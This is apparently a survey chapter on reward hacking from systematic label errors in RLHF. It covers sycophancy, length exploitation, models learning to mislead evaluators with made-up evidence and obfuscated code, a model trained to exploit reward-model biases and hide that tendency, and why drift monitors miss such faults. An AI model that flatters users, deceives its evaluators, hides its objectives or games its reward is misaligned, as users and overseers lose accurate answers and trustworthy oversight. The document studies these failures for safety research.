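With N = 4, a response at the top of the ranking becomes four times as likely, and one in the middle becomes half as likely. If the reward always ranks agreeing answers above correcting ones, best-of-4 raises agreement to 76%, as in the earlier example. Because best-of-4 depends only on the ranking, raters who prefer agreement 60/40 and raters who prefer it 99/1 produce the same policy if nothing else affects the score.

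Real scores depend on many qualities besides agreement. If the other qualities vary in the same way among agreeing and correcting answers, they multiply m₁ and m₀ equally, and a tilt of β = 5 still raises agreement to 76%. But the KL divergence would be larger than 0.46 nats, because the policy would also move toward the other qualities that raise the score. Best-of-4 would raise agreement much less. With a lead of 0.405 points for agreement, it would reach only about 34% if the other qualities spread the scores with a standard deviation of 2 points.

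### Weak and strong optimization

When β is small, e^(β·r) is close to 1 + β·r, and the change in a feature's share is approximately:

new share − p ≈ β · p(1 − p) · (mean reward gap)

The *mean reward gap* is the average reward of responses with the feature minus the average reward of those without it. Under weak optimization, its sign determines whether the feature becomes more or less common. In the example with β = 1, the predicted rise in the feature's frequency is 0.21 × 0.405, or 8.5 percentage points, and the exact rise is 9.1 points.

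Under strong optimization, a few very high scores can outweigh the averages. Shapira and colleagues show this with a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while correcting answers usually score 0 but occasionally score much more. If one correcting answer in a hundred scores 5, correcting answers average only 0.05, so the mean reward gap strongly favors agreement. With β = 0.5, agreement rises from 30% to 39%. With β = 2, it falls from 30% to about 1%, because the rare correcting answers that score 5 have weights of e¹⁰ and dominate the policy.

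A reward model that usually favors corrections may still produce a sycophantic policy if it gives extremely high scores to a few answers that agree with the user. But that policy produces answers that were rare under the base policy, so this case is closer to off-distribution reward hacking than to a mild bias among common answers.

### Tracing the gap to the labels

To connect the reward gap with what raters do, Shapira and colleagues define a *mixed-pair bias statistic*. It uses only pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, because comparing two agreeing answers reveals nothing about agreement as such. For each mixed pair, take the probability P that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, convert it to log-odds, and average over pairs of base responses:

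B(x) = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

If the Bradley-Terry rule describes the raters exactly and labels are unlimited, the mean reward gap equals B. When raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every mixed pair, B is 0.405, as in the example.

A small number of labels can create a large bias if few other labels bear on the same feature. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) removed examples containing lists from its preference data and trained a reward model on the rest. That model preferred the answer with a list 51% of the time. When pairs favoring lists were added, making up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. These percentages show how often the list version scored higher, not by how much.

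B can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons, because log-odds give great weight to lopsided results. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% recommend something so dangerous that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of mixed pairs overall, but B is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09, so weak optimization would make agreement slightly less common.

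Shapira and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible at any average win rate below 100%, but at high win rates it requires extremely lopsided losses. In the kind of case their proof uses, if agreeing answers won 80% of comparisons overall, the unpopular ones among them would have to win less than once in a million. The result therefore matters most for mild preferences, where a few glaring mistakes can plausibly cause a reversal.

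The raters' choices also may not fit any set of scores. In one of the paper's examples, which has four answers, raters usually prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b. For these preferences B is about +0.32, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores have a mean reward gap of −0.07. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap still has the expected sign if B is large compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. This condition is demanding. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a B of 0.405 guarantees a positive gap only when the predicted probabilities are off by less than 3.6 percentage points on average.

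Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that raters favor agreement most when they label answers to their own questions, because the rater is then also the user and shares the user's mistake.

### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favor agreement. They used questions, mostly factual ones, in which a user either suggests an answer while admitting doubt or challenges the model's previous answer. For each prompt they generated 128 responses, 64 with the model told to support the user's position and 64 with it told to be accurate and correct any mistake. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses.

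The mean reward gap favored agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer than when they suggested one.

Next, they divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different language model. Where the gap favored agreement, sycophancy increased with N. On the remaining prompts, which were the majority, best-of-N reduced sycophancy. The match between prediction and result is partly built in, since best-of-N selects whatever the reward model scores highest. But the test also provides evidence that a gap measured on responses written to specification predicts how optimization changes another model's ordinary responses.

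A reward that favors correction on most prompts can still make a policy more sycophantic overall. Suppose the gap favors agreement on 35% of prompts, where the base policy agrees 30% of the time, and favors correction equally strongly on the other 65%, where it agrees only 5% of the time. With the gap of 0.405 and β = 5, agreement rises to 76% on the first group and falls below 1% on the second. The overall rate roughly doubles, from 14% to 27%, because agreement on the second group could fall by at most 5 percentage points.

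Shapira and colleagues found that their language model was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts after reinforcement learning than before. They used publicly released versions of the model from before and after this training, so the comparison doesn't show that the gaps they had measured caused the increase.

The 30% to 40% figure is also uncertain. An instruction to support the user may make answers warmer or less hedged as well as more likely to agree, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Some prompts contain no false belief, such as one where the user guesses that the model's favorite color is blue. In one of the paper's prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer, so rewarding agreement would be right. The reward models are also small by current standards.

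### When the labels show no bias

Sycophancy can also arise by routes other than the chain from mixed pairs to a sycophantic policy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open language model with public training data. Its preference training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. They found that when a user objected to a correct answer, the model abandoned it 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after.

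The preference pairs gave no reason to expect this. A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user, and the preferred answers agreed very slightly less on average than the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. By that measure, labels like these should discourage sycophancy.

Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the models that had written the answers. In about half the pairs, the developers had automatically preferred an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, to one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. When the researchers trained on these pairs alone, the rate reached 35%, and when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers, it fell to 0.6%. They concluded that the policy learned the difference between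 the two models' behavior, not a habit that was obvious in the preferred answers. When they trained the model only to imitate the preferred answers, the rate rose less than half as much as it did with DPO.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about mixed pairs, which assumes that raters' preferences are known for every pair of answers to a given prompt. Only 4% of OLMo 3's preference examples had more than one turn, and none showed a model giving in to an objection. The reward for giving in must have come from how the training generalized. Relabeling the mixed pairs would not have revealed that reward, because their labels were mostly right.

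Yang and colleagues used different questions and a series of increasingly forceful objections to test the same model before and after DPO. The rate at which it abandoned correct answers rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. The size of the effect evidently depends on the test, partly because the starting rates differ.

High starting rates also make other increases look smaller than they are. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, Yang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models agreed 80% to 92% of the time before any preference training. Preference training raised the rate for one of them, Tülu 3, from 84.8% to 92.0%, an increase of only seven points that doubles the odds of agreement. These rates are averages over many prompts, so the odds formula applies only roughly. The same model abandoned correct answers less often after preference training (45.1%, down from 50.9%), so the training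 did not make it more sycophantic in general.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The reweighting formula describes the policy that training would ideally reach. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, examined how reward errors affect the path there. They studied *policy gradient*, the standard family of methods for reinforcement learning with language models, which makes responses with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. In the simplest version of their model, each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, that determines its probability:

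rate of change of y's logit = π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

A response's influence on its own logit is thus proportional to how often the policy already gives it. Shang and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is wrong only on a sufficiently improbable set of responses, training on it produces nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. This is compatible with the reweighting formula, which lets a rare response take over if its score is high enough, because Shang and colleagues limit rewards to between −1 and 1 and consider a fixed amount of training. Their guarantee weakens exponentially as training continues.

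They divide reward errors by their effect on the true reward:

| Error in the proxy reward | Typical effect |
|---|---|
| A poor response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can settle on the poor response |
| A poor response, more common than the best one, scores above average but below the best | Harmful: the policy can stall near the poor response |
| An inferior response has the wrong score, but one below the starting average | Benign: the response still loses probability |
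| An improbable response has the wrong score | Benign: the response has little influence |
| A mediocre response, more common than the best one, scores too low | Beneficial: the policy no longer stalls near it |

A reward error can help because policy gradient can favor a common response over a better but rarer one. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8, and all others had −1. The policy first concentrated on the mediocre response, which had started out more likely, and then made little further progress. With the mediocre response's reward changed to −1, the policy moved straight to the best one. This error saved more time when the best response was rarer at the start.

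The improbability argument does not apply to a systematic label error on common responses, because it depends on the total probability of all the responses that the proxy scores wrongly. Each exact wording of an agreeing answer about antibiotics is extremely unlikely, but together such answers make up 30% of the base policy's output. If the proxy also scores them above corrections, the error is of the first harmful kind. Even if corrections score highest, overrating a common false answer can slow training.

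The direction of an error on common responses also matters. A proxy that scores agreeing answers too low does little damage when the better answer corrects the user, because the policy should move away from agreement anyway, but it would do damage when the user is right.

These proofs assume a single prompt, a policy much simpler than a neural network, and exact gradients rather than estimates from samples. In a real language model, training on one prompt also changes the answers to other prompts, so an error that is harmless on one prompt might matter on another.

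Shang and colleagues tested some consequences by training four small language models against 13 reward models each and checking which measure of a reward model's accuracy best predicted improvement. Predictions usually improved when the measure ignored mistakes in which the worse answer still scored below the policy's average. Giving less weight to mistakes on improbable answers didn't consistently help, so such mistakes are probably not the main reason accuracy predicts results poorly. No measure's correlation with improvement reached 0.4, and some correlations were negative. The researchers used another reward model's scores as the true reward, so if that model shared a bias with the 13 under test, the experiment would have counted the resulting behavior as an improvement.

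## Cases from trained models

Developers usually judge a newly trained model by its reward score, how often people or other models prefer its answers, and its results on fixed tests. All three can look good when a model exploits the reward with ordinary-looking answers that evaluators also like. In several documented cases, people found the exploit only by making a comparison that the usual checks left out, or after the model was in use.

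### Longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gain from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained language models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question is the one that got more upvotes on StackExchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers following different instructions (to be unhelpful, for example), and the instructions determined which was labeled better, without anyone comparing the answers.

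Answers grew longer on all three datasets. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the rewards before and after training within each group. Better content should raise the reward even among answers of similar length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
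| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens per answer, before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few of the trained model's answers were short enough to compare with the starting model's. The researchers therefore also trained a model with three times the KL penalty, which lowers the tilt strength β from 25 to about 8. Its answers averaged 120 tokens. Its reward gain was much smaller, and only 15% of that gain remained among answers of similar length, so length still accounted for most of it.

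Next, they replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Training on this reward worked about as well as training on the learned one, as the last two rows show. The win rates came from language models imitating human judges, and these may favor length, but that can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the model trained on length alone.

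Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding by repetition, so the model could reach the target length only by writing more descriptively. If so, part of the change was a real improvement. On Stack, however, much of the length seems to have been unnecessary. When the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, the resulting model's answers averaged 148 tokens and beat the standard RLHF model's longer answers in 57% of comparisons.

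The labels favored longer responses only mildly, but the reward models favored them strongly. During training, the reward models had low confidence on most pairs. Their high-confidence predictions mostly favored the longer response, and so did the great majority of those that were wrong.

The exploit was not visible in the usual measurements, since both the reward and the win rate rose. Earlier researchers had noticed that RLHF made answers longer but had largely dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. Comparing answers of similar length showed how much of the reward depended on length.

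Answers in WebGPT's preference data averaged 169 tokens, so the reward model's training data probably included answers of around 230 tokens, though the starting policy rarely produced them. In RLCD, the trained model's answers were about twice as long as the average answer in the preference data, so the exploit is less clearly in-distribution.

### Wrong answers that convince evaluators

Persuasive errors are harder to spot than extra length because they can deceive even people who are looking for them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch, using two tasks with known correct answers.

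In the question-answering task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. An evaluator could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, an evaluator could run a program on test cases and had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and paid them more for correct judgments.

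The researchers tried two reward models for question answering, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too little human data to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

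| Task and source of the reward | Change in evaluators' approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed. With the Chatbot Arena reward, it fell from about 52% to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in which questions it failed.

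The evaluators remained careful after RLHF, using their full three minutes on the passages as before and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But after RLHF, the model's arguments contradicted themselves less often, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, an evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but was easier to recognize as wrong.

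Human approval, the check that many developers rely on most, therefore rose. Wen and colleagues also tried a *probe*, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It did little better than chance on the RLHF model, although in earlier work a similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues could see the problem only because they had answers from readers who had no time limit and a full set of tests for each program.

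Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the cause of these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the question-answering reward models never saw the passage, so they could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it. The model being trained saw little of the passage, because the training code cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question.

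A model in that position can't earn a higher reward by being right more often. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their models chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model that could read the whole passage and reason before answering, and gave the reward model the passage too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Under the old restrictions, the newer model's accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but the newer model or the added reasoning may explain part of the difference.

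Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many developers have to shorten long inputs, and said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check it. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper presents its setup as standard practice without mentioning either choice.

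The critique covers only part of the evidence. It includes retraining for only one of the three versions and no repeat of the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, the code shortened about a third of the problems, which is a less severe flaw, and the critique includes no retraining for that task. The acceptance rates remain good evidence that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, but they are weak evidence about how often this happens when both the model and the reward model have the information they need.

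### Flattery in GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favors agreeable answers.

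Changing only the weights in a combined reward can reverse which answer it favors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a frank one, while user feedback scores it 1 point above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the flattering answer is 0.2 points behind, but lowering the primary signal's weight to 60% puts it 0.1 points ahead. Under the reweighting formula that Shapira and colleagues use, with β = 5, a base policy that flatters 30% of the time would flatter 14% of the time at the 80% weight and 41% at the 60% weight.

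Before the release, OpenAI's checks gave mixed results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, including those for behavior, but none that OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy |
| A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some found the behavior slightly "off" and worried about tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |

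The update's numbers were favorable, but testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured some of the same things that training rewarded. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and usage patterns. If users approve of flattery, a more flattering model will do better both in training and in the test. The expert testers relied instead on OpenAI's written principles for model behavior and their own judgment.

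OpenAI recognized the problem after the release from early usage, internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good.

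OpenAI's diagnosis is less certain than the timeline. The company called it an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the thumbs signal while keeping the other changes. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. This fits Shapira and colleagues' untested conjecture that people favor agreement most when they rate answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT users do. The memory changes may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

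### Goblins

A later fault in OpenAI's models was less serious, but the company explained its cause in more detail. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, the models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward used to train a single personality.

ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI used a separate reward to train the model to follow these instructions. To find out why goblins were appearing in the model's answers, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This percentage doesn't measure how much higher the scores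 were.

With GPT-5.4, the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions explain some of this, because a model told to be playful will use more whimsical language even without a faulty reward.

But the habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI found that creature words increased during training by nearly the same proportion in both kinds of response, even though the reward applied only to the Nerdy ones. The reweighting formula would not predict this, because it treats each prompt separately, while real training on one prompt also affects the answers to others.

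OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Some of the playful answers that earned a high reward contained creature words, so the model used those words more often. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as later training examples, which made the words more common still. GPT-5.5's training examples mentioned goblins and gremlins many times, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

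Evaluation scores didn't fall and training metrics didn't jump, so neither revealed the cause. A single "little goblin" in an answer is harmless and can even be charming, so the problem was visible only in the share of answers that contained the word "goblin".

People noticed the habit before any monitoring detected it. After the GPT-5.1 release, users complained that the model was too familiar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked for creature words to be included. The check showed that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming at the time. The company found the link to the Nerdy personality only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

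OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so the company added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the published instructions twice told the model not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

### A model taught about reward-model biases

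In the goblin case, a rewarded habit spread to new situations. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, deliberately produced a broader spread. After training on text stating that reward models favor certain behaviors, their model began to show ones that its training had never rewarded.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, invented 52 biases that reward models might have. One was a bias toward giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate, even where chocolate doesn't belong. The researchers continued training a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic blog posts, paper abstracts and company memos that presented these biases as established findings. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model. The other five biases did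 not affect the simulated reward model's scores, and the researchers left out any example answer where one of them could have applied.

For each bias, the researchers measured how often the model acted on it in answers where it could have done so. Reading the documents barely changed this rate, but training on 47 of the biases also raised it for the five held-out ones. If the model had learned only 47 separate habits, its rate on the other five should not have changed.

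In another test, the researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias in reward models, such as a preference for text formatted as computer code. They then asked about a different article. The model tended to apply the new bias in its answer, more often than when an article attributed a similar preference to some other entity. The researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general tendency to follow whatever reward-model preferences it had information about.

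The model was also trained not to reveal this tendency, so questioning it directly was an unreliable check. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data identified the tendency by finding the documents about reward-model biases, but the team that could only converse with the model did not identify it.

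Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization, pairing answers that exploited many biases with answers that exploited few. The resulting model also exploited the five held-out biases more often. Training the model only to imitate high-scoring answers produced weaker generalization, so the effect seems to depend on the training method as well as the documents.

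Marks and colleagues got information about the biases in 11.4% of attempts by asking their model to continue a third-person description of "the assistant". In the replication, this almost never worked once the model had been trained to hide its tendency.

These experiments show that a model can generalize from some reward errors to others it has only read about, but not that ordinary training produces such models. The biases were fictional, and the documents stated them outright, whereas a model in normal training would have to infer real reward errors from scattered evidence. The researchers also rewarded dozens of the described biases, which gave the model unusually consistent evidence that acting on such descriptions earns reward. The auditing result has a similar limitation, because real training data may contain no small set of documents that reveals the behavior.

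### Human mistakes and badly built rewards

Of these cases, GPT-4o comes closest to a human label error. A thumbs-up may accurately record that a user liked an answer, but it is a mistaken label if the developer treats it as a sign that the answer was good. How OpenAI weighted the reward signals also mattered, since OpenAI said the primary signal had previously limited sycophancy.

In the length case, people supplied the WebGPT labels and slightly preferred longer answers. Singhal and colleagues did not check whether those answers were better, so the preference may have been partly correct. Answers also grew longer on RLCD, where no human had compared them, so human error isn't necessary for the effect. The way reward models learn from a mild imbalance explains at least part of it.

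Wen and colleagues' question-answering results come mainly from a badly built reward. The reward models never saw the passage, so even perfect labels could not have taught them to check an answer against it. The programming reward used no human labels. The researchers built it to copy a human shortcut, so it shows what could happen if raters checked programs that way.

The goblins also came from a badly designed reward, as far as OpenAI has explained. The company doesn't describe how it built the Nerdy reward, so the source may have been human raters who liked whimsical metaphors. In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers planted the errors themselves.

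In none of these cases has anyone traced a specific mistake by raters from the labels to a trained model's behavior. For GPT-4o, someone would have to re-annotate the users' ratings to see whether their mistakes favored flattery. OpenAI would then have to retrain the model with corrected labels and leave the rest of the update unchanged.

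## Why distribution-shift alarms miss systematic label error

A *distribution-shift alarm* is any monitor that warns when a policy's responses stop resembling the data used to train its reward model. Such alarms are useful because a reward model's scores are unreliable for unfamiliar text. But when raters repeatedly make the same mistake about ordinary answers, the reward model learns that mistake from many examples. It then scores those answers wrongly, and the alarm doesn't go off because they resemble the training data.

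### Changed inputs and wrong labels

Suppose a reward model learned from comparisons of medical answers, and its developers then use it to score answers about contract law. The correct choice between two legal answers is the same as before, but the reward model has no labels to go on. This is *covariate shift*. If z stands for a prompt together with two responses, then:

P_new(z) ≠ P_train(z), while P(correct label | z) stays the same

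Under systematic label error, the inputs can stay exactly as they were:

P_new(z) = P_train(z), while P(recorded label | z) ≠ P(correct label | z)

Careless raters also record wrong labels, so this inequality covers label noise too. An error is systematic if its frequency depends on which answer has some feature:

P(mistake | the worse answer has the feature) > P(mistake | the better answer has the feature)

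With pure noise, these two probabilities are equal. In the earlier antibiotics example, the feature is agreement with the user. The user is wrong, so the answer that agrees is worse, but raters choose it in 73% of mixed pairs. If the user were right, the same preference would produce mostly correct labels.

Raters can cure covariate shift by labeling some legal answers, but more labels from the same raters won't correct their shared mistake about antibiotics.

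Distribution shift and systematic label error often occur together. A policy trained on biased labels changes its mix of responses, so a sensitive alarm may well go off. However, the alarm would be reacting to the new mix, and training on correct labels can change the mix just as much.

### Two worlds with the same data

In a hypothetical second world, a bacterium causes flu and antibiotics cure it. Users ask the same questions, the base policy gives the same answers, and raters pick the agreeing answer in the same 73% of mixed pairs. The only difference is that most of those raters are right.

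Developers in both worlds have the same prompts, responses and labels. If they use the same settings, they train reward models that give the same scores, and optimizing against those scores produces the same policy. A monitor that uses only the prompts, responses, labels and scores therefore gives the same readings in both worlds. If it sounds an alarm in our world, where the policy is learning a falsehood, it also sounds one in the other world, where the policy is learning a truth.

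Randomness in rating or training doesn't change this. Any given dataset is as probable in the world where the raters are wrong as in the matching world where they are right, so the alarm goes off equally often in both. A monitor that caught 90% of systematic label errors would also raise a false alarm in 90% of the matching cases where the raters were right.

Developers need outside information to tell the worlds apart. A medical reference book would work, and a language model trained on medical text might too, because that text would differ between the worlds. Patterns within the preference data can raise suspicion. For example, developers might notice that raters who take longer choose the correction more often. But to conclude that the correction is right, they would have to assume that slower raters are more accurate, which they can't confirm from the preference data.

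Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a version of this argument for panels of automated judges. Leaving aside a constant offset for each prompt, they write judge j's score for a response as its true quality q plus that judge's error eⱼ. Now take any function h of the response, add it to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

(q + h) + (eⱼ − h) = q + eⱼ

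A good response that the judges rate accurately and a poor response that they all overrate can receive the same scores, with the same differences between judges. Afrin and Shihab conclude that nobody can identify such a shared error from the scores without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

The outside measure can also be misleading. If researchers use a stronger model's score in place of true quality, random errors in that score look exactly like an error shared by all the judges. Afrin and Shihab show that comparing two outside measures removes this distortion if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The errors would not be independent if both measures came from models trained on labels from similar raters.

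### What the usual monitors measure

| Monitor | What it measures | What it can catch | Under systematic label error |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | How far the policy's distribution has moved from the base policy's | Collapse into rare or repetitive responses | Rises, but no more than if the labels were right |
| Response likelihood | How probable a response is under the base policy | Gibberish and strange wording | Stays normal when the favored responses are common |
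| Distance in the reward model's internal space | How far a response is from the base policy's usual responses | Responses with rare features or combinations of features | Stays small when the favored responses are common |
| Ensemble disagreement | How much several reward models differ about a response | Scores that the training data don't pin down | Stays low when all the models learn the same mistake |
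| Held-out accuracy | How often the reward model matches raters on new pairs | Memorization and poor fit | Stays high, because the new labels contain the same mistake |
| Frequency of chosen features | The share of responses with a feature such as agreement | Large changes in any feature that someone thought to count | Rises, without showing whether the rise is an error |

KL divergence is the usual measure of drift during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that it combines all changes in probability into one number, regardless of what they mean, so a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone while barely increasing the divergence. In the earlier example where agreement rose from 30% to 76%, the divergence was only about 0.45 nats, and it would have been the same if the user had been right.

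KL divergence is better at detecting collapse than at identifying which reward a model is exploiting. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) tested several simple monitors on an image generator trained with multiple rewards. Human experts judged that the generator had begun to exploit one reward by step 200. KL divergence spiked sharply, but the measurements for all the rewards changed suddenly together, so they did not show which one was at fault. Average rewards varied too much between prompts to be a reliable alarm.

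The likelihood of individual responses is an even weaker sign of a mild bias. If the reward depends only on agreement, optimization makes agreeing answers more common but leaves their probabilities relative to one another unchanged. A typical agreeing answer from the trained policy is therefore as likely under the base policy as a typical agreeing answer from the base policy. The average likelihood under the base policy can change only if agreeing and correcting answers differ in likelihood.

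A frequency monitor detects the change if someone has chosen to count agreement. The same survey describes such counts as useful for known weaknesses but unsustainable as a general approach, because new exploits keep appearing. Even a well-chosen count can't show whether a rise in agreement from 30% to 76% is a fault, because that depends on how often the users were right.

### Distance inside a reward model

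Some newer alarms compare responses by a reward model's internal representation of them instead of their wording. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, designed a reward model that would make this comparison more meaningful. It compresses each response into a short list of numbers and computes the score from that list alone. In simplified form, training maximizes:

I(S; Y) − λ · I(X; S | Y)

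X is the input, S is the compressed representation and Y is the rater's choice. I(S; Y) measures how much information the representation contains about the choice, and I(X; S | Y) measures how much else it retains about the input. A larger λ makes the model discard more. This is meant to remove features irrelevant to human preferences, such as quirks of the training examples.

To detect reward hacking, Miao and colleagues group the trained policy's responses into clusters in this internal space. They measure the distance from each cluster's center to the nearest base-policy response, multiply it by the number of responses in the cluster, and add up the results. When they trained a policy against an ordinary reward model, this total jumped between steps 600 and 700, as a group of outlying responses appeared.

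*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, instead measures each response's distance from the average base-policy response, adjusted for how much those responses vary. It flags a response if the chance of a distance that large is below 1%, and tracks the share of responses flagged. The separation described earlier between normal responses and those GPT-4 identified as reward hacking held across four language models and fifteen datasets.

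Both measures would probably miss the change in the antibiotics example. The cluster index depends on how far each cluster is from the nearest base-policy response, and 30% of the base policy's answers already agree with the user. A cluster of agreeing answers would therefore be close to one of those answers and add almost nothing to the index, however large the cluster became.

A simple calculation shows why the newer measure has the same difficulty. Suppose one direction in the internal space records only whether a response has a certain feature, and a share p of base-policy responses have it. Along that direction, a response with the feature is this many standard deviations from the average:

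√((1 − p) / p)

The distance is 1.5 for agreement, with p = 30%, and 9.9 for a feature found in 1% of responses. If this were the only direction, the 1% test would flag distances above about 2.6, so it would catch the rare feature but not agreement. The threshold for the total distance is higher in a space with more directions.

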